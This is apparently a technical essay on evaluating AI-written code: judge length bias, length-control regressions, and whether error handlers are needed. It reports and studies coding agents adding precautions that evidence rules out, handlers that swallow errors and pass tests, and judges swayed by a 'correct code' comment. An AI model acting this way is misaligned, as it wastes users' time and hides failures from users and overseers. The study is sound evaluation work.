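Judges may still reward error handling, even though the weight they gave it did not differ significantly from the weight developers gave it. Both groups may have weighted it heavily, or both very little, and 500 pairs may be too few to detect a small difference. The rubric also describes the better response as having "comprehensive" error handling, with no mention of whether the program needs it. For edits, one reward model gave more weight than developers did to a related item that covers type checks and graceful handling of errors.

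### What a raw score can show about an unnamed dimension

If a judge gives the altered model a higher score for error handling, that shows only that this judge, with this prompt, rates the new code more highly. The model may have written better handlers, or the score may have risen because the model wrote more handlers, added confident comments, or made the code more readable.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,962 programs of varying quality, mostly by damaging good code in controlled ways. They found that judges ranked the programs fairly well but scored them too low. This harshness would not by itself create or hide transfer if the judge took the same amount off both models' scores, because the deduction would cancel out when the experimenter subtracted one from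 the other. The judges also did worse than simple rule-based metrics on non-functional quality, such as readability and maintainability. This matters more, because researchers most want a judge for those dimensions.

If the error-handling score rises while the programs get shorter, longer code cannot be the reason. If it rises while the efficiency and security scores stay the same, a halo effect is less likely, though the judge's overall impression of the code could still affect one score more than another. A score that does not rise is ambiguous, because a judge that penalizes verbose-looking code may mark down handlers that the program needs.

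Kadam accepts using judges to assess aspects of readability that metrics miss, but only if researchers calibrate them against human ratings and control for length and presentation. The same conditions make sense for error handling. None of these studies tested whether a judge can tell a necessary handler from a useless one.

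## How can code be compared at equal length?

A judge may give a program a higher score partly because it is longer. *Length control* is any method that estimates what the score would have been if the outputs had been equally long. The experimenter can adjust the scores afterwards with a regression, or have the judge compare outputs of similar length. Researchers developed both approaches for chatbot answers. Using them on code takes more care, because necessary checks also add lines.

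### Adjusting the scores with a regression

Dubois and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions for chatbots. An LLM judge compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with an answer from a fixed baseline model. The tested model's score is its *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Models could raise their win rates by writing longer answers, so the method estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

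They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become more than 50%. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

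φ × tanh((length of the model's answer − length of the baseline's answer) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the length difference across instructions, and the coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the judge. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before.

Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero, as if the answers were equally long, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

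Suppose the model term is 0.1, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61. The total is 0.71, which gives a win rate of 67%. With the length term at zero, the win rate is 52.5%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from length. If the answer had been two standard deviations longer instead of one, the uncontrolled win rate would have been only slightly higher, at about 70%.

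Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition.

| Model | Win rate: concise / ordinary / detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise / ordinary / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
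| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

Length control almost eliminated the effect of the prompts on Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it only reduced the range from 15 points to 12. The remaining difference may not be an error, since a detailed answer can be better. Length control also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

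The method can inflate the score of a model whose bad answers are short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. Bad answers were then always short, so the regression attributed their failure to their length. The win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncontrolled one. A model that sometimes writes broken stubs instead of programs could benefit in the same way.

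An experimenter can guard against this by comparing only programs that pass their tests. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, applies this restriction to its size and complexity scores.

Some judges score each output separately instead of choosing between two. For these scores, *NoeVera* (2026) regresses score on the logarithm of length for each system, with an allowance for each task, and reports the predicted score at 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change any ranking.

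### Comparing outputs of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), object to correcting for length after the judge has seen answers of different lengths. They argue that longer answers tend to win because they contain more information. Length alone doesn't help. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, it won less than half of its comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

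AdapAlpaca, an alternative from Hu and colleagues, compares each answer with a reference of similar length. GPT-4 writes five references for each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and the judge uses the one from the same band as the tested answer. Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare answers with AlpacaEval's usual references and with references of similar length. The table gives the win rates of models told to be concise.

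| Model | People, usual reference | Length-controlled regression | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |

GPT-4's length-controlled win rate was 24 points higher than the rate at which people chose its concise answers over much longer references. Hu and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the regression is unreliable, but the regression estimates the win rate at equal length. When the references were also short, people chose GPT-4's concise answers 29.6% of the time, which is less than 6 points below the regression's estimate.

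This defence doesn't work for the other two models, where the regression's estimates were still about 18 and 22 points too high. The matched comparison isn't a perfect standard either, because each length band is wide and comparing two short answers may give a different result from comparing two long ones. Still, the judge's win rates in AdapAlpaca were within 1.2 points of human raters' for all three models, whether the answers were concise or detailed.

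Experimenters can also match programs by length, but this means discarding some. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares how models represent programs in different languages. The average Rust program in its data was six times as long as the average Python program. Keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters reduced this ratio to 1.61, but left as few as 146 programs for some languages.

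In a transfer test, the experimenter could have both models write several programs for each task, pair programs whose lengths differ by no more than 10%, and drop tasks that have no such pair. The dropped tasks may well be those where the altered model added a handler, so the remaining sample could exclude real improvements as well as padding.

### Measuring the length of a program

Chatbot studies usually measure length in words, characters or *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. For code, a single total can mislead, because two outputs with the same number of tokens could be a long program and a short one with many comments. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), Pan, Sun and colleagues measured the share of comments in models' output on programming problems. Comments made up 0.1% of the output from OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of the output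 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two solved almost the same proportion of problems (81.0% and 81.5%).

It is better to count code and comments separately. For code, statements are a steadier unit than lines, because a programmer can spread one statement over several lines without changing it. The regression can then have a term for each:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + φ₁ × difference in statements + φ₂ × difference in comment lines)

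The experimenter would scale both differences, as Dubois and colleagues do. Chatbot Arena uses a similar method, *style control*, to adjust for length, headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024). An experimenter testing for transfer to error handling should not add a term for the number of handlers, because setting that term to zero would remove the improvement the test is meant to detect.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) applied this kind of regression to code. It showed developers two completions from different models as they worked, and collected 11,604 votes on ten models. The regression adjusted for completion length and response time. The coefficient for length was 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so one additional unit of length on the study's standardized scale multiplied the odds of a vote by about 1.2. After the adjustment, a few models in the middle of the ranking swapped places but the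 overall tiers hardly changed, so length was not the main reason for the ranking.

The strength of this effect varies, so an experimenter shouldn't borrow φ from another study. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimated a length coefficient of 0.17 in one stage of voting, with an interval that included zero, and 0.39 in the next.

A simpler way to check whether comments influence the scores is to score every program twice, once as written and once with comments and docstrings removed. If the gain in error handling disappears from the stripped programs, the comments were responsible for it. This check works less well when the unnamed dimension is readability, because removing comments also removes useful explanations.

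Removing comments from the finished programs is better than telling the models not to write them, because a comment can change the code that follows it. When Pan and colleagues gave weaker models correct comments from stronger ones, the share of problems the weaker models solved rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. Random text of the same length lowered that share by 17.9 points.

Rates per line should be reported with counts per program. In *Show and Tell* (2025), Bohr had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a tool for checking data files under several prompts, 40 times each. One prompt asked for minimal code, ruled out defensive code unless explicitly required, and included two short examples. It reduced the average program from 2,560 tokens to 759, but the number of defensive checks per line of code rose from 0.049 to 0.073. Bohr calls this a denominator effect, because the essential checks remained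 while the code around them shrank. If the lines of code decreased in proportion to the tokens, the number of checks per program fell by more than half, even though the rate alone would suggest that the model had become more defensive.

Kadam reports maintainability issues both per thousand lines and per program for a technique that generates several programs and keeps the one with the fewest issues. On both measures, it had fewer issues than prompting, planning and three other techniques. Per program, it had 0.47 to 0.90 issues depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for the best of the others. Its programs were 2% to 13% shorter than single attempts, so extra lines could not have lowered its rate per thousand lines. Kadam also uses a length-controlled judge for readability.

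### Necessary code also adds length

The main objection to length control is that it can erase a real improvement. Suppose an altered model writes the same code as the untouched model on half of the tasks. On the other half, which involve reading a report, it adds a handler for a missing file, as in function C, which makes the program three lines longer. The judge ignores length but favors the handler, so it chooses the altered model's program 73% of the time on these tasks and 50% on the others, for an overall win rate of 61.5%.

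In these data, the altered model has an advantage only when its program is longer. Ignoring the instruction term, the regression therefore assigns the whole advantage to the length term and none to the model term. The length-controlled win rate is 50%, which means no improvement.

Now suppose a different judge rewards any three additional lines, whatever they contain. It would make exactly the same choices, so no one could tell from the regression which judge made them. Setting the length term to zero is right only for the second judge.

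*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar problem with written answers. All six judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with typical rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet two groups of answer sheets, averaging about 230 and 520 characters per answer, had nearly the same mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868, which suggests that the judges were not simply rewarding length. Within a question, the longer answers tended to cover more of the marking criteria, so removing the effect of length would have removed credit for completeness.

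Human scores can help separate a judge's bias from real quality. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of answers to questions about code repositories, measured how answer length correlated with the gap between the judges' scores and human scores. If longer answers are simply better, both sets of scores should rise with length and the gap should stay the same. The correlation was 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. This approach assumes that the human raters have no preference for length themselves.

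Another option is to test the judge before the experiment. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had judges compare an answer with the same answer plus filler, and a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that simply favored length would choose the longer answer both times. Claude tended to prefer the version without filler, and it chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 96% of cases. For code, the experimenter could add redundant validation to one copy of a program and remove a necessary handler from another.

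### When the lengths barely overlap

The regression also needs length differences that vary across tasks. If the altered model's programs are always much longer than the untouched model's, tanh is close to 1 on every task and the length term is nearly constant. The data then determine only the sum of the model term and the length term. A sum of 0.71 could be a model term of 0.1 and a length term of 0.61, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, or the reverse, which gives about 65%. The regression will still produce a figure, but the split will depend on the penalty on φ, which assigns more of the sum to the model term, and not on the judge's choices.

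Bohr's programs are a real example. Those written without style guidance averaged 2,560 tokens (standard deviation 219), and those written under the strictest prompt averaged 759 (standard deviation 76). If programs from the two groups were paired at random, the difference in length would average about 1,800 tokens with a standard deviation of about 230, so tanh would be above 0.99 for practically every pair.

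Matching would also fail, because there are no programs of similar length to pair. Dubois and colleagues tried a third method, which splits the instructions by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than the baseline's and averages the two groups' win rates. They found that it becomes unstable when either group is small, and here one group would be empty.

The effect of length can be harder to see when a study includes several models. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) examined 383 conclusions that coding agents wrote after exploring software projects. Length correlated at 0.53 with the judges' relevance scores, but it explained only another 1.6% of the variation in scores once the analysis accounted for the model, task and project. The study concludes that length did not independently drive the scores. However, some models wrote much longer conclusions than others,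 so accounting for the model also removed much of the variation in length, and the small remaining effect is weaker evidence against an independent role for length than it seems.

### A baseline told only to write more

A third set of programs can solve the overlap problem and test the length explanation more directly. The experimenter tells the untouched model to write longer code, without mentioning any quality dimension, and adjusts the instruction until its programs have about as many statements and comment lines as the altered model's. The comparison is then

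gain beyond length = score of the altered model − score of the untouched model told to write more

The baseline instruction has to be neutral. After collecting the first set of programs, Bohr asked Gemini to review and improve them for readability, maintainability and error handling. This request added 126 to 268 tokens on average and increased the number of checks per line under all four original prompts. It would make a poor baseline for a transfer test because it names error handling. Dubois and colleagues' instruction to answer with as much detail as possible is closer to neutral.

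Even a neutral request for longer code may lead the model to add some necessary handlers. The subtraction would then remove part of a real improvement, so the estimated gain would be too low.

This baseline can distinguish the two judges in the earlier example, provided that its extra lines are only padding. The judge that values the missing-file handler would prefer the altered model's programs to the padded ones, while the judge that rewards any additional line would rate both sets about equally.

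A gain over this baseline is good evidence that the altered model did more than write longer programs, but not that its judgement improved. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on chatbot answers, warns that a model's rating after style control "should not be read as pure skill", and the same applies to code. Moon and colleagues raised judges' scores by adding the two-word comment "correct code", and a useless handler can replace useful code of the same length. If a gain disappears under length control, the extra code may have been either padding or something the programs needed.

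## How can one tell whether a check or handler is needed?

To separate padding from useful code, an experimenter needs a standard that does not depend on length or on a judge's impression. A check or handler is *needed* if it meets three conditions:

- The failure it guards against can occur at that point in the program.
- This code is the right place to deal with the failure, because it can do something useful about it.
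- Nothing else already deals with it.

The table applies these conditions to the port and report functions.

| Added code | Can the failure occur? | Is this the right place? | Does something else deal with it? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B's check that the port is an integer | No | No, start-up is | Yes, the start-up check | No |
| Version B's blanket handler, if someone misspells the key | Yes | No, the function can only guess the port | Yes, Python stops and prints the misspelled word | No |
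| Function C's handler for a missing file | Yes | Yes, it knows the path and the user can correct it | Only partly, as Python prints a technical trace | Yes |

The answers can change when the surrounding program changes, even if the function stays the same. If a colleague removed the start-up check, a port of the wrong type could reach version B, which would then need its integer check, although the blanket handler would still hide the message. If function C were part of a web server, its handler would be in the wrong place, because a mistyped path could shut the server down for everyone. A handler that is needed may still not work.

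### The same task with one fact changed

Luo and colleagues' benchmark ParanoiaEval (October 2026) is based on this dependence on outside facts. It has 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source projects in Python and Go. The tasks in each pair differ only in that one includes a fact that makes a certain precaution unnecessary, while the other omits or reverses that fact.

In one pair of tasks, the agent has to replace an old expression with `int.bit_count()`, a method added in Python 3.10. In the first version, the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, so a fallback for older versions would never run. In the second, a note in the file explains that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of the module, which makes a fallback at least reasonable. The facts are never phrased as instructions such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what they imply for the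 code.

An action counts as unnecessary if the task doesn't require it and it guards against a risk more than the evidence calls for. Ordinary work, such as running one relevant test, is exempt. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record of each run and decides whether the action would be reasonable if the key fact were absent. Precautions against unrelated risks don't count, so the benchmark misses some padding. The judge agreed with human labels on 96.5% of 200 runs. It was also one of the models tested, but when Claude Sonnet 5 judged two thirds of the runs that included the key fact, no model's result changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

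Luo and colleagues calculate two main figures from the verdicts:

violation rate = share of runs *with* the fact in which the agent takes the unnecessary precaution

evidence responsiveness = 1 − (violation rate / share of runs *without* the fact in which it takes the same precaution)

Eight models attempted all 400 task versions three times, making 9,600 runs. Across all models, the agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% of runs with it, a responsiveness of 50%. In other words, they noticed the evidence but ignored it about half the time. Ordinary tests would rarely have revealed this, since 92.7% of the runs with a violation still passed.

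| Model | Precaution taken without the fact | Violation rate | Responsiveness | Violation rate, avoidance tasks | Responsiveness, avoidance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 58.7% | 25.4% | 48.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 11.2% | 62.6% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.3% | 17.7% | 65.5% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
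| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 21.0% | 59.9% | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.7% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.0% | 19.2% | 53.1% | 30.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 25.5% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 12.1% |

A low violation rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that never took precautions would have a rate of zero whatever the evidence. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest violation rate, but this is partly because it takes few precautions even when nothing rules them out. Haiku 4.5 has a higher violation rate, but the key fact reduces how often it takes precautions by 34 points, compared with 19 for Sonnet 4.6.

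Responsiveness is also an incomplete test, because removing the fact makes a precaution permissible but not compulsory. In the `bit_count` pair, both versions have the same tests and the same two-line change as the reference solution. ParanoiaEval therefore measures whether a model leaves out unnecessary precautions, but does not penalize it for omitting necessary handlers.

### How much of this concerns redundant guards?

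Many of the violations are actions other than writing defensive code, such as running the whole test suite when the user asked for one file, making backups, or asking the user to confirm a decision again. Luo and colleagues found 44 such situations in records of developers working with coding agents and sorted them into four groups of 50 task pairs each.

| Group | What the fact establishes | Example of an unnecessary precaution | Without the fact | With the fact |
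|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The failure cannot occur | A type check on a value that the program already guarantees | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Transfer | Someone or something else is responsible | A second validation layer around a library that validates | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Mitigation | How much precaution the user wants | Running more tests than the user asked for | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| Acceptance | The user has accepted the risk | Moving a file aside instead of deleting it | 54.0% | 19.3% |

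The avoidance tasks are the most relevant to redundant guards, but the agents responded much less on them. Haiku 4.5, the most responsive model overall, took just as many precautions when the failure was impossible as when it was possible. Its good overall score came mainly from the mitigation and acceptance tasks. Anyone studying defensive boilerplate should therefore look at the avoidance results separately. Only 17 of the 50 avoidance pairs concern values that the program, its types or a schema already guarantee, as in the port function. Others concern backups, file locks or retries.

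The location of the evidence may explain some of the gap. The user's instruction states the relevant fact for mitigation and acceptance, but for avoidance the fact is usually in the project's files, where an agent can more easily overlook it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a real difference in judgement. The result is the same for the user, since an agent that doesn't look for the start-up check will write version B even if it would have understood the check.

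Developers were also less satisfied with work that contained unneeded precautions. Twenty developers rated 800 runs that had passed their tests, without knowing which model produced them or what the judge had decided. Average satisfaction was 2.58 out of 5 for runs with an unnecessary precaution and 3.85 for runs without one. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with one unchanged, compared with 78% of the runs without. Small violations, such as one or two extra lines or one quick extra test run, still lowered satisfaction to 3.05. The ratings reflected running time as well as code, so they don't isolate the effect of a redundant guard, but the gap was similar on avoidance tasks, at 2.72 against 3.82.

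### Evidence of missing checks

Older studies mostly found the opposite problem. In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (2025), Li, He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer on CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java tasks from real projects. They classed 43.1% of the programs that compiled as less robust than the human versions, 42.9% as equally robust, and 14.1% as more robust.

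The measure behind these percentages compares the conditions in the two programs, meaning the individual yes-or-no tests in statements such as `if`, `for` and `while`:

robustness index = (shared conditions + extra conditions) / conditions in the human version − 1

A negative index means the model's program is "less robust" than the human's. The index adds the conditions found in both programs to those found only in the model's, which gives the total number of conditions in the model's program. It therefore compares how many conditions each program has and ignores what they check. If the human version checks two arguments for null (Java's "no value") and the model's version has two unrelated conditions but no null checks, the index is 0 and the programs count as equally robust.

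Li and colleagues also read 400 of the programs with negative scores. About 90% of the problems they found were missing conditional checks, most often for null. This is better evidence than the index, although they again used the human code as the standard for what the programs should contain.

The index also rewards padding, because it counts every added condition as a gain in robustness. The same study introduced RobGen, which includes a technique for making a model more likely to write `if`. With this technique, the average number of conditions in programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B rose from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with about 2 in human programs. But the share of the human conditions that the model reproduced rose only from 42% to 50%, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Other models passed slightly more tests with RobGen.

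In *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023), Ren, Ye and colleagues studied exception handlers instead of checks. They gave ChatGPT 92 Java tasks chosen because something could go wrong in them, and two experienced Java developers reviewed the results. Exception handling was incomplete in 81 programs. The researchers then tried three increasingly detailed prompts.

| Prompt | Incomplete handling | Wrong exception | Misuse of try-catch | Good practice |
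|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| "Please pay attention to potential exceptions" | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Names the exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| Names the exception and the condition that causes it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The general reminder more than halved the number of incomplete programs, but misuse of try-catch quadrupled. Each program received only one label, and "incomplete" took priority, so some of the misuse may already have been present in programs labeled incomplete. The most detailed prompt produced good code in 89 cases, typically with an `if` that tested for the specific problem. This suggests that ChatGPT could write suitable checks once it knew when the failure would happen, information that the definition of need also requires.

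The figure of 81 probably overstates how many programs lacked a needed handler. Ren and colleagues judged completeness by the Java documentation, which lists the exceptions each method can throw. A method that can throw an exception in general may be unable to do so in a particular program, for instance if an earlier line has checked the index.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. So did *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), which reviewed 492 Python programs from three small models and gave missing exception and corner-case handling its own category. Current models usually work as agents that can read the rest of a project and run its tests. Complaints have shifted towards excess, but omissions still occur. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two LLM judges compared agents' successful patches (sets of code changes) with human patches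 for the same problems. About 20% of the agents' patches left out something the human patch did, and about a third handled edge cases differently. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a new handler is padding just because recent models tend to add too many.

### What if the model cannot see the callers?

About 70% of the problems Li and colleagues found belonged on the first line of the function, where a function normally checks its arguments. Whether such a check is needed depends on what the calling code passes in. A model given only a description and a signature lacks this information, so it is reasonable for it to add the check.

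Not every extra guard is padding. Luo and colleagues count a precaution as a violation only when the available evidence rules out the need for it. In a transfer test with isolated functions, there will be many guards whose need can't be either established or ruled out. The experimenter should put these in a separate category or show the model the functions' callers.

However, not knowing the callers doesn't justify every kind of guard. A specific check that stops with a clear message takes a line or two and helps whoever made the mistake, while version B's fallback hides the mistake. Guards also rely on assumptions about callers. If another program stored its port as the text `"9000"` and converted it later, version B would reject this usable value and return 8080. The defensive programming prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tells the agent to choose a deliberate response to each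 bad input and then test the valid inputs again, because a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug.

The objection is weaker for an agent that has the whole project, because it can search for every call to `get_port` and find the start-up check. A library's public functions are an exception, since even the library's developers don't know what code will call them in the future. It makes sense to check arguments in those functions, but usually not to repeat the checks in each internal function they rely on.

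### Deleting the code and rerunning the tests

Building task pairs like those in ParanoiaEval takes a lot of work. An easier method is to remove the added code and see whether any tests fail. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu did this on a large scale in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026). They collected 6,728 successful patches by 18 models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if undoing it made a test fail.

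The weakness of this method is that tests don't cover everything. When Goel and colleagues applied it to the human developers' own patches, 434 of 1,317 code blocks (33%) appeared unneeded. They then had an LLM write *probes*, short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs and print the results. They ran the probes on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If the full patch behaved like the developer's version and the reduced patch did not, they reclassified the block as needed. They reclassified 363 of the 434 blocks, so about 5% of all blocks still appeared unneeded, or 3% if every patch counts equally.

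The final figure is low partly because of the method. A developer's patch always behaves like the developer's version because they are the same code, so any block that affected the probes' results counted as needed. The choice of rule determines whether agents or developers appear to write more unneeded code.

| What makes a block needed | Unneeded code blocks per patch, agents | Unneeded code blocks per patch, developers |
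|---|---|---|
| A test fails without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| A test fails, or the behaviour moves away from the developer's version | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| A test fails, or the behaviour changes in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The probes also suggest that the agents' unneeded blocks can still affect what a program does, as in version B. Only 11.5% of the blocks that the tests did not require had no effect on any probe, and these were guards that did nothing and duplicate checks. Nearly 45% changed the program's behaviour in a way that the developer's patch did not. Some, for example, raised or swallowed an exception on inputs similar to those in the tests.

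Deleting the integer check from the port function correctly shows that it is unnecessary, since tests with valid settings still pass. But deleting the missing-file handler from the report function can make it look like padding even though it is needed, because tests that only read existing files also pass without it. An experimenter has to include tests that trigger the failure, which requires deciding beforehand which failures can occur.

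The result also depends on how much code is deleted at once. Goel and colleagues undid whole blocks, so if a model had written version B from scratch, the entire function would have counted as one needed block, including its useless checks. For newly written functions, the experimenter should remove one check at a time and unwrap a `try` block without deleting the code inside it. Even then, if two checks catch the same failure, each can appear unneeded when removed alone, although removing both would break the program.

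For these reasons, deletion works better for finding suspicious code than for deciding whether it is needed. Goel and colleagues used it to clean up patches automatically, with only the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones. It found 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and only 89.1% of the patches still solved the task. When the models were asked to justify each part of their patches instead, about 66% of the blocks they dropped were unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of all unneeded blocks.

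### Types and reachability

Programmers can find some redundant checks without running the program. They can declare the type of each value and use a *type checker* to look for code that breaks the declarations. If `config` is declared as a dictionary whose values are integers, and the checker finds no violations anywhere in the program, both of version B's type checks are redundant. *Reachability analysis* is more general. It looks for any path through the program that leads to a given line, such as the one that raises an error when the port is not an integer.

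Both methods depend on the declarations being true. Python does not enforce them while a program runs, so a declaration about data from a settings file may be wrong unless something checks the file. Ordinary types also leave out many relevant facts. A dictionary of integers may lack a port entry, and no type can guarantee that a file will exist when the program tries to open it. If outside programs can call the function, analyzing this program alone can't rule out bad arguments.

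Analysis tools also have to simplify, because no tool can determine for every program whether a given line is reachable. A cautious tool will report some failures as possible when they are not. It is therefore most useful when it shows that a failure is impossible, because then the first condition for need is not met. When it reports that a failure is possible, one must still determine whether the handler belongs at this point in the code and whether other code already deals with the problem.

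### Comparing with a human patch

If a task has a human solution, the experimenter can look for checks and handlers that appear only in the model's version. Wang and colleagues did this with successful patches that were longer than the human ones. Their two LLM judges labelled 20% to 30% of these patches "overly defensive". The judges more often attributed the extra length to unnecessarily wordy code (around 60% of the patches) and changes beyond the task (50% to 65%). A patch could have several labels.

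The judges were told to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, and their instructions defined defensive code partly as error handling that the human patch lacked. They therefore did not decide independently whether each handler was needed. If the human developer forgot a necessary check and the model added it, the judges had a reason to mark the model down.

Li and colleagues also used human code as the standard, but they counted extra conditions as improvements. A program with an extra null check would therefore be labeled more robust in their study and could be labeled overly defensive in Wang and colleagues' study, but neither label shows whether the value can be null.

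Human patches are still useful for finding code that deserves a closer look, and they can help test other methods. Goel and colleagues checked how well deletion identified blocks outside the functions that the developer had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, deletion scored 0.718. Block size scored 0.478, so it did not help predict whether a developer would have changed that part of the program.

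## How can one tell whether the added handlers and comments are correct?

Even a handler that a program needs can do the wrong thing when the failure occurs. Ordinary tests seldom reveal this, because a handler runs only when something fails. Tests that only read existing reports can't show whether function C's handler works or is needed.

### How often tests reach error handling

A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a software project. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. They could measure test coverage for 1,664 of the Python requests and 213 of the Java ones, all of which the projects had accepted. For each of these, they ran the project's tests, including any the agent wrote, and recorded which of the agent's new lines the tests executed.

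| Kind of line | Not run by any test, Python | Not run by any test, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Try/catch | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| Method call | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| Return | 71.4% | 39.8% |
| Assignment | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| `if` | 62.5% | 13.3% |

The contrast is much larger in Java, but the try/catch figure there comes from only 43 lines, compared with 1,356 in Python. In Python, tests missed most lines of every kind, and missed error-handling lines only somewhat more often than the rest. The researchers also labelled each line by the innermost construct around it, so an assignment inside a handler probably counts as an assignment, and the try/catch row may mostly describe the lines that open the blocks.

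The agents' own tests were of limited help. Of the 605 Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, only 22.5% included tests that ran more of the agent's new code than the existing tests did. Most of the others added tests that ran other code. Even a test that runs a handler may not check what the handler does.

### Ways a handler can be wrong

An online shop might look up its prices with this function:

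```python
def get_price(database, item):
    try:
        row = database.fetch_one("SELECT price FROM product WHERE id = ?", item)
        return row["price"]
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not read the price, using 0")
        return 0
```

Suppose the table's real name is `products`. The query then fails every time, and the shop charges nothing for any item. The calling code can't distinguish this default from the real price of a free sample. The warning leaves out the original error, so even someone who reads the log won't learn that the table name is wrong.

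This function can pass more tests with the handler than without it. Without the handler, the misspelled name stops the program, so every test that looks up a price fails, except those that check that the error reaches the caller. With the handler, those tests fail, but a test that only checks whether the order page loads will pass, and so will a test that a free sample costs 0. A test for a price of 12 fails either way. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can therefore favor the handler, which fits Karpathy's suspicion about where the habit comes from.

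A handler can also name the wrong type of exception. If function C caught `PermissionError` instead of `FileNotFoundError`, a missing file would produce a Python traceback, and a file that exists but that the program isn't allowed to read would produce the message "No report at...". The code that raises the exception can also use the wrong type. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that models writing Java often raised the general type `Exception` instead of a specific one, and that this was among the most frequent issues for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A caller that needs to handle one such failure then has to catch nearly everything.

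An error handler can also easily skip clean-up. A program may lock a file, edit it and then unlock it. If the edit fails and the handler returns early, the file stays locked, and other programs that need it may wait forever. Python has a `finally` block for instructions that must run whether or not an error occurs. The `with` statement in function C similarly closes the report automatically.

### Error handling that breaks the program

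Some handlers and checks contradict what the program is supposed to do. In *RobuNFR*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models solve short Python problems, either with no further instruction or with one of ten instructions about error handling, such as "Implement multiple exception handling strategies". The table gives the results for MBPP, a set of 427 basic problems.

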